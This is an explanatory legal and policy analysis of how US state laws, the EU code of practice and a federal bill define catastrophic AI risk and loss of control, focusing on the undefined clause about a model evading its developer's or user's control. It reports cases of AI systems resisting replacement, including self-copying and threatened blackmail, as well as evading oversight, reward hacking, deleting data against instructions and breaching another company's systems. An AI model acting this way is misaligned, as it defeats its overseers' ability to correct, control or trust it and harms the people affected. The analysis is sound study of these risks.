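# Loss of control without a human misuser in legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk

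## How laws and developers define catastrophic AI risk

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and the duties in all three depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage through one of three kinds of conduct. The third kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers set out their own definitions in published safety policies, where most of the danger levels describe a person misusing a model to hurt others. But a model can escape control without anyone misusing it. A company could therefore follow its own policy closely and still have few safeguards against the third kind of conduct.

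### Models, developers and frameworks

The California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model that is trained on a broad data set and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its initial training.

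Researchers use the word "frontier" more loosely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models of the day. A legislature needs a threshold that a company can check before it starts training. A count of the operations used in training provides one, though it measures what the model can do only indirectly.

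A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework" and define as protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. In practice, the developer names the dangers it watches for, describes its tests, and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards.

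### Why legislators began to require published frameworks

Developers were writing frameworks before any state required them. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, at a summit in Seoul. California's legislature was then working on a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors. These included a "kill switch" requirement, an obligation to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how lawmakers then fell back on what the industry was already doing.

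Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice. In their California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found the industry opaque in key areas and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish what they know about their systems and outsiders get the means to check it. Newsom signed the resulting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, that September.

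Compulsory disclosure responds to what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong remedy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the safety practices, and the state collects the results as evidence for later policy. New York's legislators gave a more direct reason in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. They acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but added that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient".

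New York's governor signed a first version of that act on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the earlier text with one close to California's. Illinois had enacted its own law by July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, so in December 2026 only California's is in force. The framework requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts later, on 1 January 2028.

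Opinions differ on how much this achieves. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. CSIS regards the measures that everyone accepts as a lowest common denominator. Both can be right. New York and Illinois require a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but they let the developer choose those thresholds. The laws define the danger by its result and leave the developer to work out which testable capabilities could lead to it. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. This penalty for breaking commitments does not cover thresholds that the company left out of its framework.

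### The shared definition in three parts

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two, so one description covers all three states.

The definition first requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Ten thousand small frauds that add up to a billion dollars would probably not count unless a court treated them as one event. New York's legislators also specified that a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so a stock-market slump after an AI accident does not count toward the $1 billion.

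The definition also requires a causal link to the developer's model. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. The link can run through the model's development, storage, use or deployment, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk while it is still on its developer's own computers and no customer has used it. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

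The last part is conduct. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

1. giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

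The model is the grammatical subject of all three items, but they assume different people are involved. The first requires someone for the model to help, a weapon-maker who uses it as a tool. Because the definition excludes lawful federal work, that person will nearly always be a misuse actor, someone who deliberately uses a model to cause harm.

The second item requires that no human was meaningfully supervising, so it does not presuppose a human misuser. Its comparison with a human offender seems intended to avoid a legal difficulty, since murder and theft normally require a guilty state of mind and it is hard to see how a court would find one in software. The computer scientist Professor Yoshua Bengio made the same comparison at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, when he said that AI agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". Agents are AI systems that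 carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools and networks. The item's wording would also seem to cover some cases with a human misuser, such as an extortionist who sets an agent to work and then stops watching it.

The only people the third item mentions are the developer and the user, who have lost control of the model. California was the first to add this clause, and none of the three states defines "evading".

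### What loss of control ordinarily means

Outside the statutes, loss of control in everyday use means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The closest thing to a common reference on the subject is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Its advisers include nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines loss of control more narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

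The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code. Systemic risks come from wide adoption across society, such as effects on jobs and on people's capacity to think for themselves. Of the risks in the state definition, weapons assistance is malicious use and evading control is a malfunction. Unsupervised crime could be either, depending on whether anyone directed the model to commit it. The state definition does not include systemic risks, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does include societal risks.

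Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The system must be capable of undermining human control. It must also have a propensity to do so, since a system may be able to disable its monitoring without tending to do it. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to run code and move money. The usual worry about the second condition is misalignment, where the system's behavior conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Training can produce misalignment by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

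Loss of control typically involves no human misuser, but the definition does not require this. Bengio and colleagues allow that a person might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be freer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise covers both accidental and intentional scenarios, including a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system. Few writers define control itself, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out to do. It argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, and set aside passive loss, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

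Researchers dispute whether any of this will happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach for the United Nations in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control,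 but it declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

### Four ways to define a risk

The definitions so far differ in what they measure, and there are four possibilities.

A definition by outcome names the harm. The state laws do this with their 50 casualties and their billion dollars.

A capability-based definition describes what a model can do. The International AI Safety Report's list of relevant abilities includes autonomous replication, a model's ability to create or maintain copies of itself. A developer can test for this ability before anyone is harmed.

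A definition by actor specifies who would do the harm with the model's help. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. The definition specifies novices because the same answers might barely help an experienced virologist. The relevant measure is uplift, the increase in a misuse actor's chance of success over what other available means would give.

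Loss of control can be defined as a relation between people and an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as people having no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts by itself. This definition does not mention damage or a person who caused it.

The four kinds of definition give different results for the Hugging Face breach. By outcome, it is a catastrophe only if the losses were enormous, though it may still be evidence of a foreseeable risk of something worse. By capability, it proves that the agents could break into another company's systems, but a human criminal might have used the same ability, so capability alone does not show whether anyone meant the harm. Definitions based on the actor do not apply, because no novice or hostile state was using the agents and nobody's chances of causing harm improved. By the state of control,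 the result depends on which definition of loss of control is used. The breach comes close to meeting the UN panel's wording for the period when the agents were running loose, but it does not meet the definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people did halt it.

Most developers' thresholds combine the second and third ways, and the state laws start from the first. Which of the four covers harm that no human intended?

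## The legal clause on a model evading control

The state definition lists three kinds of conduct, called here the weapons clause, the crime clause (which also covers cyberattacks) and the evasion clause. The evasion clause is nine words long, and California's act leaves "evading" and other terms in it undefined. The code section that Counsel Stack reproduces defines "affiliate", "deploy" and "property", but not "control" or "user".

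The definition determines which risks a developer must assess, plan for and describe truthfully, but it does not prohibit anything. The developer's own lawyers and safety staff are therefore the first to interpret it, probably long before any judge does.

### Reading the definition for an accident

The act does not define "foreseeable and material risk" (full text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it, even if nobody intended it. A developer assessing whether a model could help someone build such weapons can study past attempts to build them. But there are few recorded cases of models escaping control, so the foreseeability of that risk has to rest largely on experiments.

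*SB 53* (2025), a September staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes several incidents of this kind. In one, a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer intended for the new version. In another, researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The analysis adds that experts disagree considerably about the size of the risk.

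A developer who shares the sceptics' view could decide that an escape is foreseeable but not a material risk. The act leaves room for this, because it exempts statements about catastrophic risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Dismissing loss of control as a whole category would be harder, because the legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and list loss of control as an example, alongside hacking and biological attacks.

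"Materially contribute" is easier to satisfy for an escape than for misuse. When a person attacks others with a model's help, the developer can argue that the attacker would have managed without it. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, counted harm by "an intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely, which is close to what safety researchers call uplift. The enacted laws have no such rule, and it would not apply to an escape anyway, since no attacker stands between the model and the harm.

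The New York act, in the version on the New York State Senate site, preserves a developer's right to assert that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. After a model escapes, the developer could point to a customer who gave an agent too many permissions, or to a flaw in a cloud provider's software.

The size requirement applies regardless of intent, but it affects which accidents count. "Property" includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count toward the $1 billion. The early costs of an escape would probably come from investigation, rebuilding systems and lost business, and it is unclear how much of this is "damage to, or loss of, property". An escape that people stop before anyone suffers serious harm can at most be evidence of a catastrophic risk, and the incident reporting rules cover it separately.

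The meaning of "evading" is less clear, because the evasion clause lacks the crime clause's comparison with a human offender and can be read in two ways. On a functional reading, a model evades control whenever its own behavior puts it out of reach, even if the cause is a bug that launches new processes faster than engineers can stop them. On a purposive reading, the behavior must be aimed at avoiding control, as when an agent hides its activity from a monitor.

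Ordinary usage favors reading "evading" as requiring a purpose, since people rarely evade taxes or the police by accident. But California courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the findings group loss of control with malfunctions, which require no purpose. A functional test is also easier to apply because nobody has to establish what a model was trying to do. A developer that prepares only for evasion that looks deliberate risks a court adopting the functional test.

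On either reading, the harm must arise from an incident "involving" a model that evades control, but the evasion itself need not cause the deaths. If an agent disables its monitoring and then causes a chemical leak through an ordinary mistake, both events plausibly belong to one incident.

The exclusions do little to narrow the evasion clause. The exclusion for publicly accessible information concerns what a model tells people, so it mainly limits the weapons clause. The exclusion for harm caused in combination with other software applies only if the model did not materially contribute, in which case the harm usually could not be attributed to the developer anyway. It does not exempt an agent just because the agent works through other companies' programs.

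The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government is harder to apply if a model escapes while a federal agency is lawfully running it. The text does not settle whether the risk comes from the agency's lawful activity or from the escape, which was not something the agency did.

California's act repeats the definition in its whistleblower protections, which are in the Labor Code. This version uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", so the model itself does not have to meet a computing threshold. The act can therefore protect a safety employee at a frontier developer who warns that a smaller model might escape, even though the company's published framework only has to cover its frontier models.

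### How the clause changed in drafting

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, had no clause on a model evading control. Its provision on autonomous systems covered severe harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in ways that would be criminal for a human. But *SB 1047*, that year's staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill as a strong answer to dangers that included "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems".

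The evasion clause first appeared in SB 53 when the bill was a much smaller measure about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments by the bill's author on 27 February 2025, and the 5 March text in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025* (2025) already included a model "evading the control of its developer or user" in its definition of "critical risk". The definition established what an employee could warn about without retaliation. That version of the bill did not require developers to assess the risk.

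A month later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) paraphrased the clause as evading the oversight and control of "developers or deployers". The word in the bill is "user", which could mean anyone with an account, whereas a deployer is usually a business that runs a model as part of a service.

By July the bill required large developers to publish safety protocols, and its definition said a catastrophic risk had to involve a "dangerous capability". In its analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the capacity to evade control as one of these capabilities. Developers would also have had to describe how they tested for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user. The drafters evidently considered evasion separate from both malfunction and misuse.

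The September amendments were meant to answer the bill's opponents. The committee's analysis describes them as narrowing the bill and mentions that the definition of dangerous capabilities had been merged into that of catastrophic risk. However, not all of the changes narrowed the bill.

| Element | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
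| Developer's link to the harm | Its activities "will result in" the harm | They will "materially contribute" | They will "materially contribute" |
| Events that count together | No limit | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Conducting one or assisting in one | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Those requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human intervention | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
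| Evasion | A model evading control | The capacity to evade control | A model evading control |

The lower casualty number broadened the definition, but nearly every other change in the September column narrowed it. For unintended harm, the change to the list of crimes matters most. The March draft included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence, the categories closest to an accident. The enacted crime clause names crimes such as murder, extortion and theft, which normally require intent, so an accidental killing by an unsupervised model does not obviously fall under it. Such a killing would count only if it came under the evasion clause.

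Removing the word "capability" also changed what a developer must determine. Under the July text, a laboratory test could show that a model had a dangerous capability in the statutory sense. The enacted text instead requires the developer to judge whether there is a foreseeable risk of an incident in which the model *is* evading control. The difference is small for weapons assistance, because a capable model will help once someone asks and the safeguards fail. But a model that is able to evade control may never do so. The enacted wording therefore makes a model's propensity to evade control part of the legal question, although the act does not use the word "propensity". The act still refers to capability in the separate duty to set thresholds.

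### The New York and Illinois texts

New York adopted the evasion clause in March 2026, when it amended the RAISE Act to use California's definition of catastrophic risk. The act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had used the term "critical harm", which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) summarizes as at least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage of $1 billion or more, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's autonomous conduct. The original act also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that prohibition.

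Law firms have since described the result in conflicting ways. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts New York's threshold at 100 people. Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, correctly gives it as more than fifty, but adds that the model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The statute contradicts both. In the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), section 1420(3) has "more than fifty people" and the evasion clause ends with "user". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reproduces the clause correctly.

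The mistaken 100-person figure comes from the repealed text, as does the $100 million minimum in computing costs that Levi and colleagues also attribute to New York. Wiley's qualifier appears a few lines later in the statute, in the definition of incidents that developers must report, where it applies to a model that deceives its developer. It would be circular in the evasion clause, because the statute would then define catastrophic risk partly by an increase in catastrophic risk. A developer that relied on Wiley's mistaken version might leave some evasions out of its assessment because they did not seem to raise the risk enough.

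Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the California and New York definitions identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats them as the same. The governor of Illinois signed the state's act on 6 July 2026. The engrossed bill has the same casualty threshold, the same exclusions and the same unqualified evasion clause, and law firms' summaries of the final act agree with it.

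Courts can still reach different decisions under identical definitions, because the rest of each act differs. New York's findings cover catastrophic risks but don't mention malfunctions or loss of control, and the Illinois act has no findings before its definitions. A judge in either state would therefore have less guidance on the purpose of the evasion clause than a judge in California, and might consult California's findings.

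The New York act also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. An escaped model that copied itself onto a server in Manhattan would arguably be operating in the state, even if its developer had never offered it to New Yorkers.

### Control by the developer or by the user

Suppose a user orders an agent to copy itself off the developer's servers and keep running after the developer closes the account. The agent obeys its user but escapes its developer's control. The evasion clause seems to cover this case, even though it involves a human misuser, because the word "or" means that evading either the developer or the user is enough.

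The same reasoning would make the clause too broad. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its developer's rules, so one could call every jailbreak an evasion of the developer's control. Any misuse that began with a jailbreak would then fall under the evasion clause if the harm was large enough. A model that refused a user's order because of its developer's rules would also be evading the user's control.

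A court could avoid both results by asking whether the user or the model evaded control. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the developer's rules and then uses the model. An agent that copies itself to a new server and conceals the copy is itself evading control, even though a person asked it to. This seems the most sensible distinction, though the text doesn't make it explicit.

The same test excludes most cases of theft. A thief who copies a model's weights and runs them elsewhere has ended the developer's control, but the model itself has not evaded it. The list of incidents that developers must report also separates theft of weights from loss of control. Harm from a stolen model can still count under another clause, because the developer's "storage" of the model is one of the activities that may contribute to the harm. For example, if the model gives the thief expert help with a biological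 weapon, the weapons clause applies.

If the thief instead uses the model for a cyberattack and directs it closely throughout, no clause seems to apply, because the crime clause requires the absence of meaningful human supervision. July's draft would have covered this attack, since it counted assisting in a cyberattack as a dangerous capability. The gap is odd because the same attack would fall within the current definition if the thief left the model to carry it out unsupervised.

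The stolen model might later escape the thief too. Whether the clause covers this may depend on whether a thief is the model's "user". A developer could argue that "user" means only people with permission to use the model. The act does not limit the word in this way, and such a limit would defeat the clause's purpose when nobody responsible is in charge.

Developers of open-weight models give up control when they publish the weights for anyone to download. Publication by itself does not satisfy the clause, because giving up control is different from a model evading it. The clause can still cover these models because it includes the words "or user". If a model escapes from a company that downloaded it, it has evaded its user's control. The developer's deployment may have contributed, since "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification.

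SB 53 does not require anyone to be able to recall such a model, and it did not adopt the "kill switch" requirement of SB 1047. The committee's amendments of July 2025 would only have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The Assembly committee stressed in its analysis that developers would not have to keep that ability. The enacted text does not require any disclosure about shutdown either.

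Later changes to the model make responsibility harder to trace. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law now applies to them. If it does, "its frontier developer" could mean the company that made the original model or the one that altered it.

### Overreach and inattention

An agent can cause great harm while doing exactly what it understood its task to be. The Assembly committee's September analysis discusses this under the heading of loss of control. It describes a system that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, built to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to drive in circles inside a harbor, crashing into other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The analysis compares this to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the workshop floods. It also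 discusses systems that, "beyond malfunctions", have shown a rudimentary ability to evade human oversight.

Staff analyses do not bind a court, but this one supports a distinction between pursuing a badly specified goal and getting around the people in charge, which alone is evasion in the ordinary sense. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because some of the committee's own examples of evasion would not meet the statutory test. OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps automated programs off a website. It was trying to evade the website's control, but the act covers only the developer's and the user's. Models that were losing at chess hacked the opposing program, which was also neither their developer nor their user. The model that inserted its code where its replacement was to go fits the test much better. Blackmailing an engineer to prevent a replacement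 is an attempt to defeat the developer's control, but because it relies on pressure, it might fit better under extortion in the crime clause.

Suppose a hospital group tells an agent to reduce its computing costs, and the agent deletes a backup system that intensive-care wards depend on, killing 120 patients. Nobody had tried to stop the agent, though anyone with access could have. On the purposive reading, it evaded no one. The same is probably true on the functional reading, since the agent was never out of reach. A human employee who did the same thing would not be guilty of murder, but might be guilty of manslaughter if grossly negligent, and the March draft could have covered the agent on that basis. The enacted definition probably does not cover it, which would leave one of the simplest kinds of AI agent accident outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk.

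The result changes if the agent interferes with its supervision. If it switches off an alert because the alert keeps interrupting the deletion, it has removed a means of control. A functional reading would cover this whatever the agent's reason. A purposive reading would cover it only if avoiding the alert was a goal rather than a side effect, and it may be impossible to tell which from the agent's logs.

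An unsupervised cyberattack is easier to classify. Suppose an agent attacks a payment network while nobody is watching, though its developer could switch it off at any moment. The developer nominally has control, and the model has not evaded it. The crime clause still covers the attack because it depends on whether people actually supervise the agent, and keeping a log that no one reads is hardly meaningful oversight. If the agent falsified the log to hide the attack from its supervisors, the evasion clause might apply as well.

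Neither clause fits a case in which people are watching, nothing deceives them and they still fail to act. An operator might see an agent disconnecting parts of a power grid and take it for maintenance. The developer would argue that the oversight was meaningful even though it failed, and that the agent evaded nobody. The counterargument would be that a person who cannot understand what an agent is doing does not provide meaningful oversight. That counterargument becomes stronger as agents work faster and on more complicated tasks, and the word "meaningful" gives a court some room to accept it.

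### One incident or many

The single-incident requirement suits an attack or an explosion, but an escaped model might do its damage slowly and in many places. Suppose a model copies itself onto 10,000 machines and each copy steals $150,000 over six months. The total is $1.5 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold.

The copies are probably all one "frontier model", since the act treats a model as something with a particular set of weights, and the copies all have the same weights. The thefts are less clearly one "incident". The July text would have covered them as a scheme or course of conduct, but the legislature removed those words. A developer would certainly argue that it meant to exclude what they described, as courts often infer from such a removal.

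The escape is best treated as the incident, and the thefts as its consequences. American courts have long faced a similar question in insurance cases when deciding how many "occurrences" a series of losses amounts to, and most count causes rather than injuries. Under that approach, one escape is one incident, however many victims it has. The duty to construe California's act liberally also supports this reading.

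This answer does not apply when no model escapes. Thousands of companies may run the same model, and a training defect may lead each company's agent to steal or destroy a little, separately and without any copying. The harms all originate in the developer's work, but no event connects them. If a court counted the training as the incident, almost any widespread defect would qualify, and the word "single" would exclude very little. Such damage can probably exceed $1 billion without qualifying as a catastrophic risk under the act.

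## Loss of control without harm, and when it must be reported

Most losses of control will cause far fewer casualties or much less damage than the state laws require for a catastrophic risk. Separate rules determine which of these incidents a developer must report to a government, and they differ mainly on whether an incident must hurt someone before it has to be reported.

### The condition and the damage

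Losing control of something is different from the damage that may follow. A driver whose brakes fail on an empty road has lost control of the car, even if it rolls to a stop in a field. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that other safety-critical industries often use the term without requiring an injury. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has deviated from its flight path or that a remote pilot cannot command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean that a radioactive source is missing.

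Definitions for AI are less consistent about whether to include the consequences. A RAND report on emergency preparedness, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes them, describing failures of oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The ordinary definition leaves them out and describes a state, which can begin without anyone noticing because it concerns what people could do if they tried. For example, an engineer may not learn that an agent ignores the stop command until she first sends it.

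A reporting rule also needs a triggering event, such as an agent switching off its monitor or copying its weights to an outside server. The deadlines in California's act, the EU's code of practice and the main federal bill all start when the developer discovers the event. A developer with weak monitoring can therefore go for months without having to report it.

### The EU code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

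The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The part of the code on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition refers only to control, not to casualties or sums of money.

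The chapter adds a list of behaviors from which such risks may emerge: conflict with what people intend or value, deception, power-seeking, resistance to having its goals changed, reasoning about itself, self-replication, self-improvement, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously. Ordinary software can show some of these. Any serious bug makes a program behave in ways people didn't intend. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet far more often than he had planned, clogging thousands of computers. The code's glossary defines deception as behaviors that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", which doesn't require intent. A model that gives the same wrong drug dosage every time meets this definition. Power-seeking and resistance to goal changes are much harder to find in conventional programs.

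The code has other conditions that exclude ordinary bugs, and a faulty payroll program meets none of them. The listed behaviors are only possible sources of the risk, which is still that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale.

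A fault in a widely used frontier model might qualify, however. Stix and colleagues argue that the EU definition could already cover present-day events. Their examples include a system that cheats to score highly on a test, so that its user cannot reliably direct it to do the actual task, and a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told explicitly to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes such cases because people regained control easily. Much of the difference comes from the word "reliably". An agent that follows 999 out of 1,000 instructions is arguably unreliable if the one it violates is an instruction not to change the database.

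In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a far broader definition in September 2025. Congress has not passed their bill, S. 2938. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of these things:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
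2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
3. alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
4. operates beyond its intended scope;
5. pursues goals other than the intended ones;
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Everyday faults easily meet the items on instructions, rules and scope. A chatbot that writes 300 words when the user wanted 200 has acted contrary to its instructions. A spam filter that deletes an invoice has deviated from its operator's rules, and a backup program that copies a folder it should have skipped has gone beyond its intended scope. Unauthorized changes to safety constraints are less common, but an update that resets a firewall can cause one. Most conventional software can't pursue the wrong goal because it has nothing like an objective, though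 perhaps a recommendation engine can if it maximizes clicks when its owner wanted sales. Ordinary faults are furthest from meeting the item on subverting oversight. A frozen program that doesn't respond to the "close" button is hard to shut down, but it isn't working against the shutdown mechanism.

Only the last item in the list mentions harm, and grammatically the harm applies only to that item. A developer could still argue that the word "otherwise" implies that the other items are harmful behaviors too.

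This breadth works against the bill's own purpose. S. 2938 does not require anyone to report incidents. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and fine developers of advanced systems at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part. Among other tasks, the program would collect data on how likely a given system is to have "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios and even attempts at them. Every model eventually departs from an instruction, so on a literal reading an incident would be nearly certain for all of them, and the data would not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Testers would learn more by measuring "scheming behavior", the bill's narrower term for deceiving designers or operators.

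### Scales of severity

A definition that covers both a disobedient chatbot and human extinction needs a way to rank cases by severity. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

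To draw the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and looked for scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system would bring about some outcome. They kept those that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, including the EU's and the one in S. 2938. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were specific enough for a cost estimate. They meant to rate each on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and on persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Cost stands in for both, on a scale from 0 to 100:

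score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this logarithmic scale, a loss of $1 scores 0, $1 million scores 41, and $550 trillion, the maximum, scores 100. The threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The California statute's threshold of $1 billion in property damage scores 61, nearly the same as the playbook's.

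The scale is much less useful below that line. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none is a deviation. That degree therefore has no worked example, although it covers nearly everything that has happened so far. A loss of control that costs nothing can't be placed on the scale, because zero has no logarithm. The two ratings are also effectively one. The literature rarely gives a scenario's duration, so Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for both. An agent that did trivial damage but that nobody could shut down would score as mild, even though control matters more than cost in such a case. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and that their boundaries are not exact.

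The OECD's monitor of AI news uses a simpler distinction between an "incident", in which harm has occurred, and a "hazard", in which it plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies those deletions as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies the company's warning about unreleased models as a hazard. An agent that escaped and hurt nobody would presumably fall in the same class as that warning. The deletions did real harm, but they resemble what a badly written clean-up script might do, and users may have been able to stop the model at any time.

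### What obliges a developer to report

California's act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show that the definition of these incidents narrowed before it became law. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), that would remove some of the definition's conditions, but Congress has not passed it.

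| | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
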